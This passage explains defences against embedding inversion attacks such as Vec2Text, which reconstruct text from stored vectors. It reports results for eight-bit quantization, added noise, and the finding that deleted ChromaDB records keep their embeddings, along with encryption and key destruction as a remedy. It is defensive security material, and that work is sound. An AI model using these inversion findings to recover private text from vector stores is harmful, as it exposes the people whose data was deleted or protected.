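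Storing the numbers less precisely is a less demanding option. When Seputis and colleagues reduced text embeddings to eight bits per number, Vec2Text's score for matching word sequences fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments, with no loss in search quality. On short questions from Quora, it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. Adding random noise can also work if the amount is right. In tests by Morris and colleagues, a noise level of 0.01 greatly reduced reconstruction and barely affected search, while 0.1 made search useless. Both teams used attack models trained on unaltered embeddings, but a thief who knew about the protection could train on altered ones. Nobody has yet tried either method on the page indexes that Liu and colleagues attacked.

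Deleting a document may not remove its embedding, so old vectors need protection too. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used vector database. Searches no longer returned the records, but all their embeddings were still in the index file. In a separate test on deleted biographies of 98 living people, Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the names. Encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion reduced this to zero. This protection fails if the key can be recovered, and an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, can leave it recoverable on the disk.
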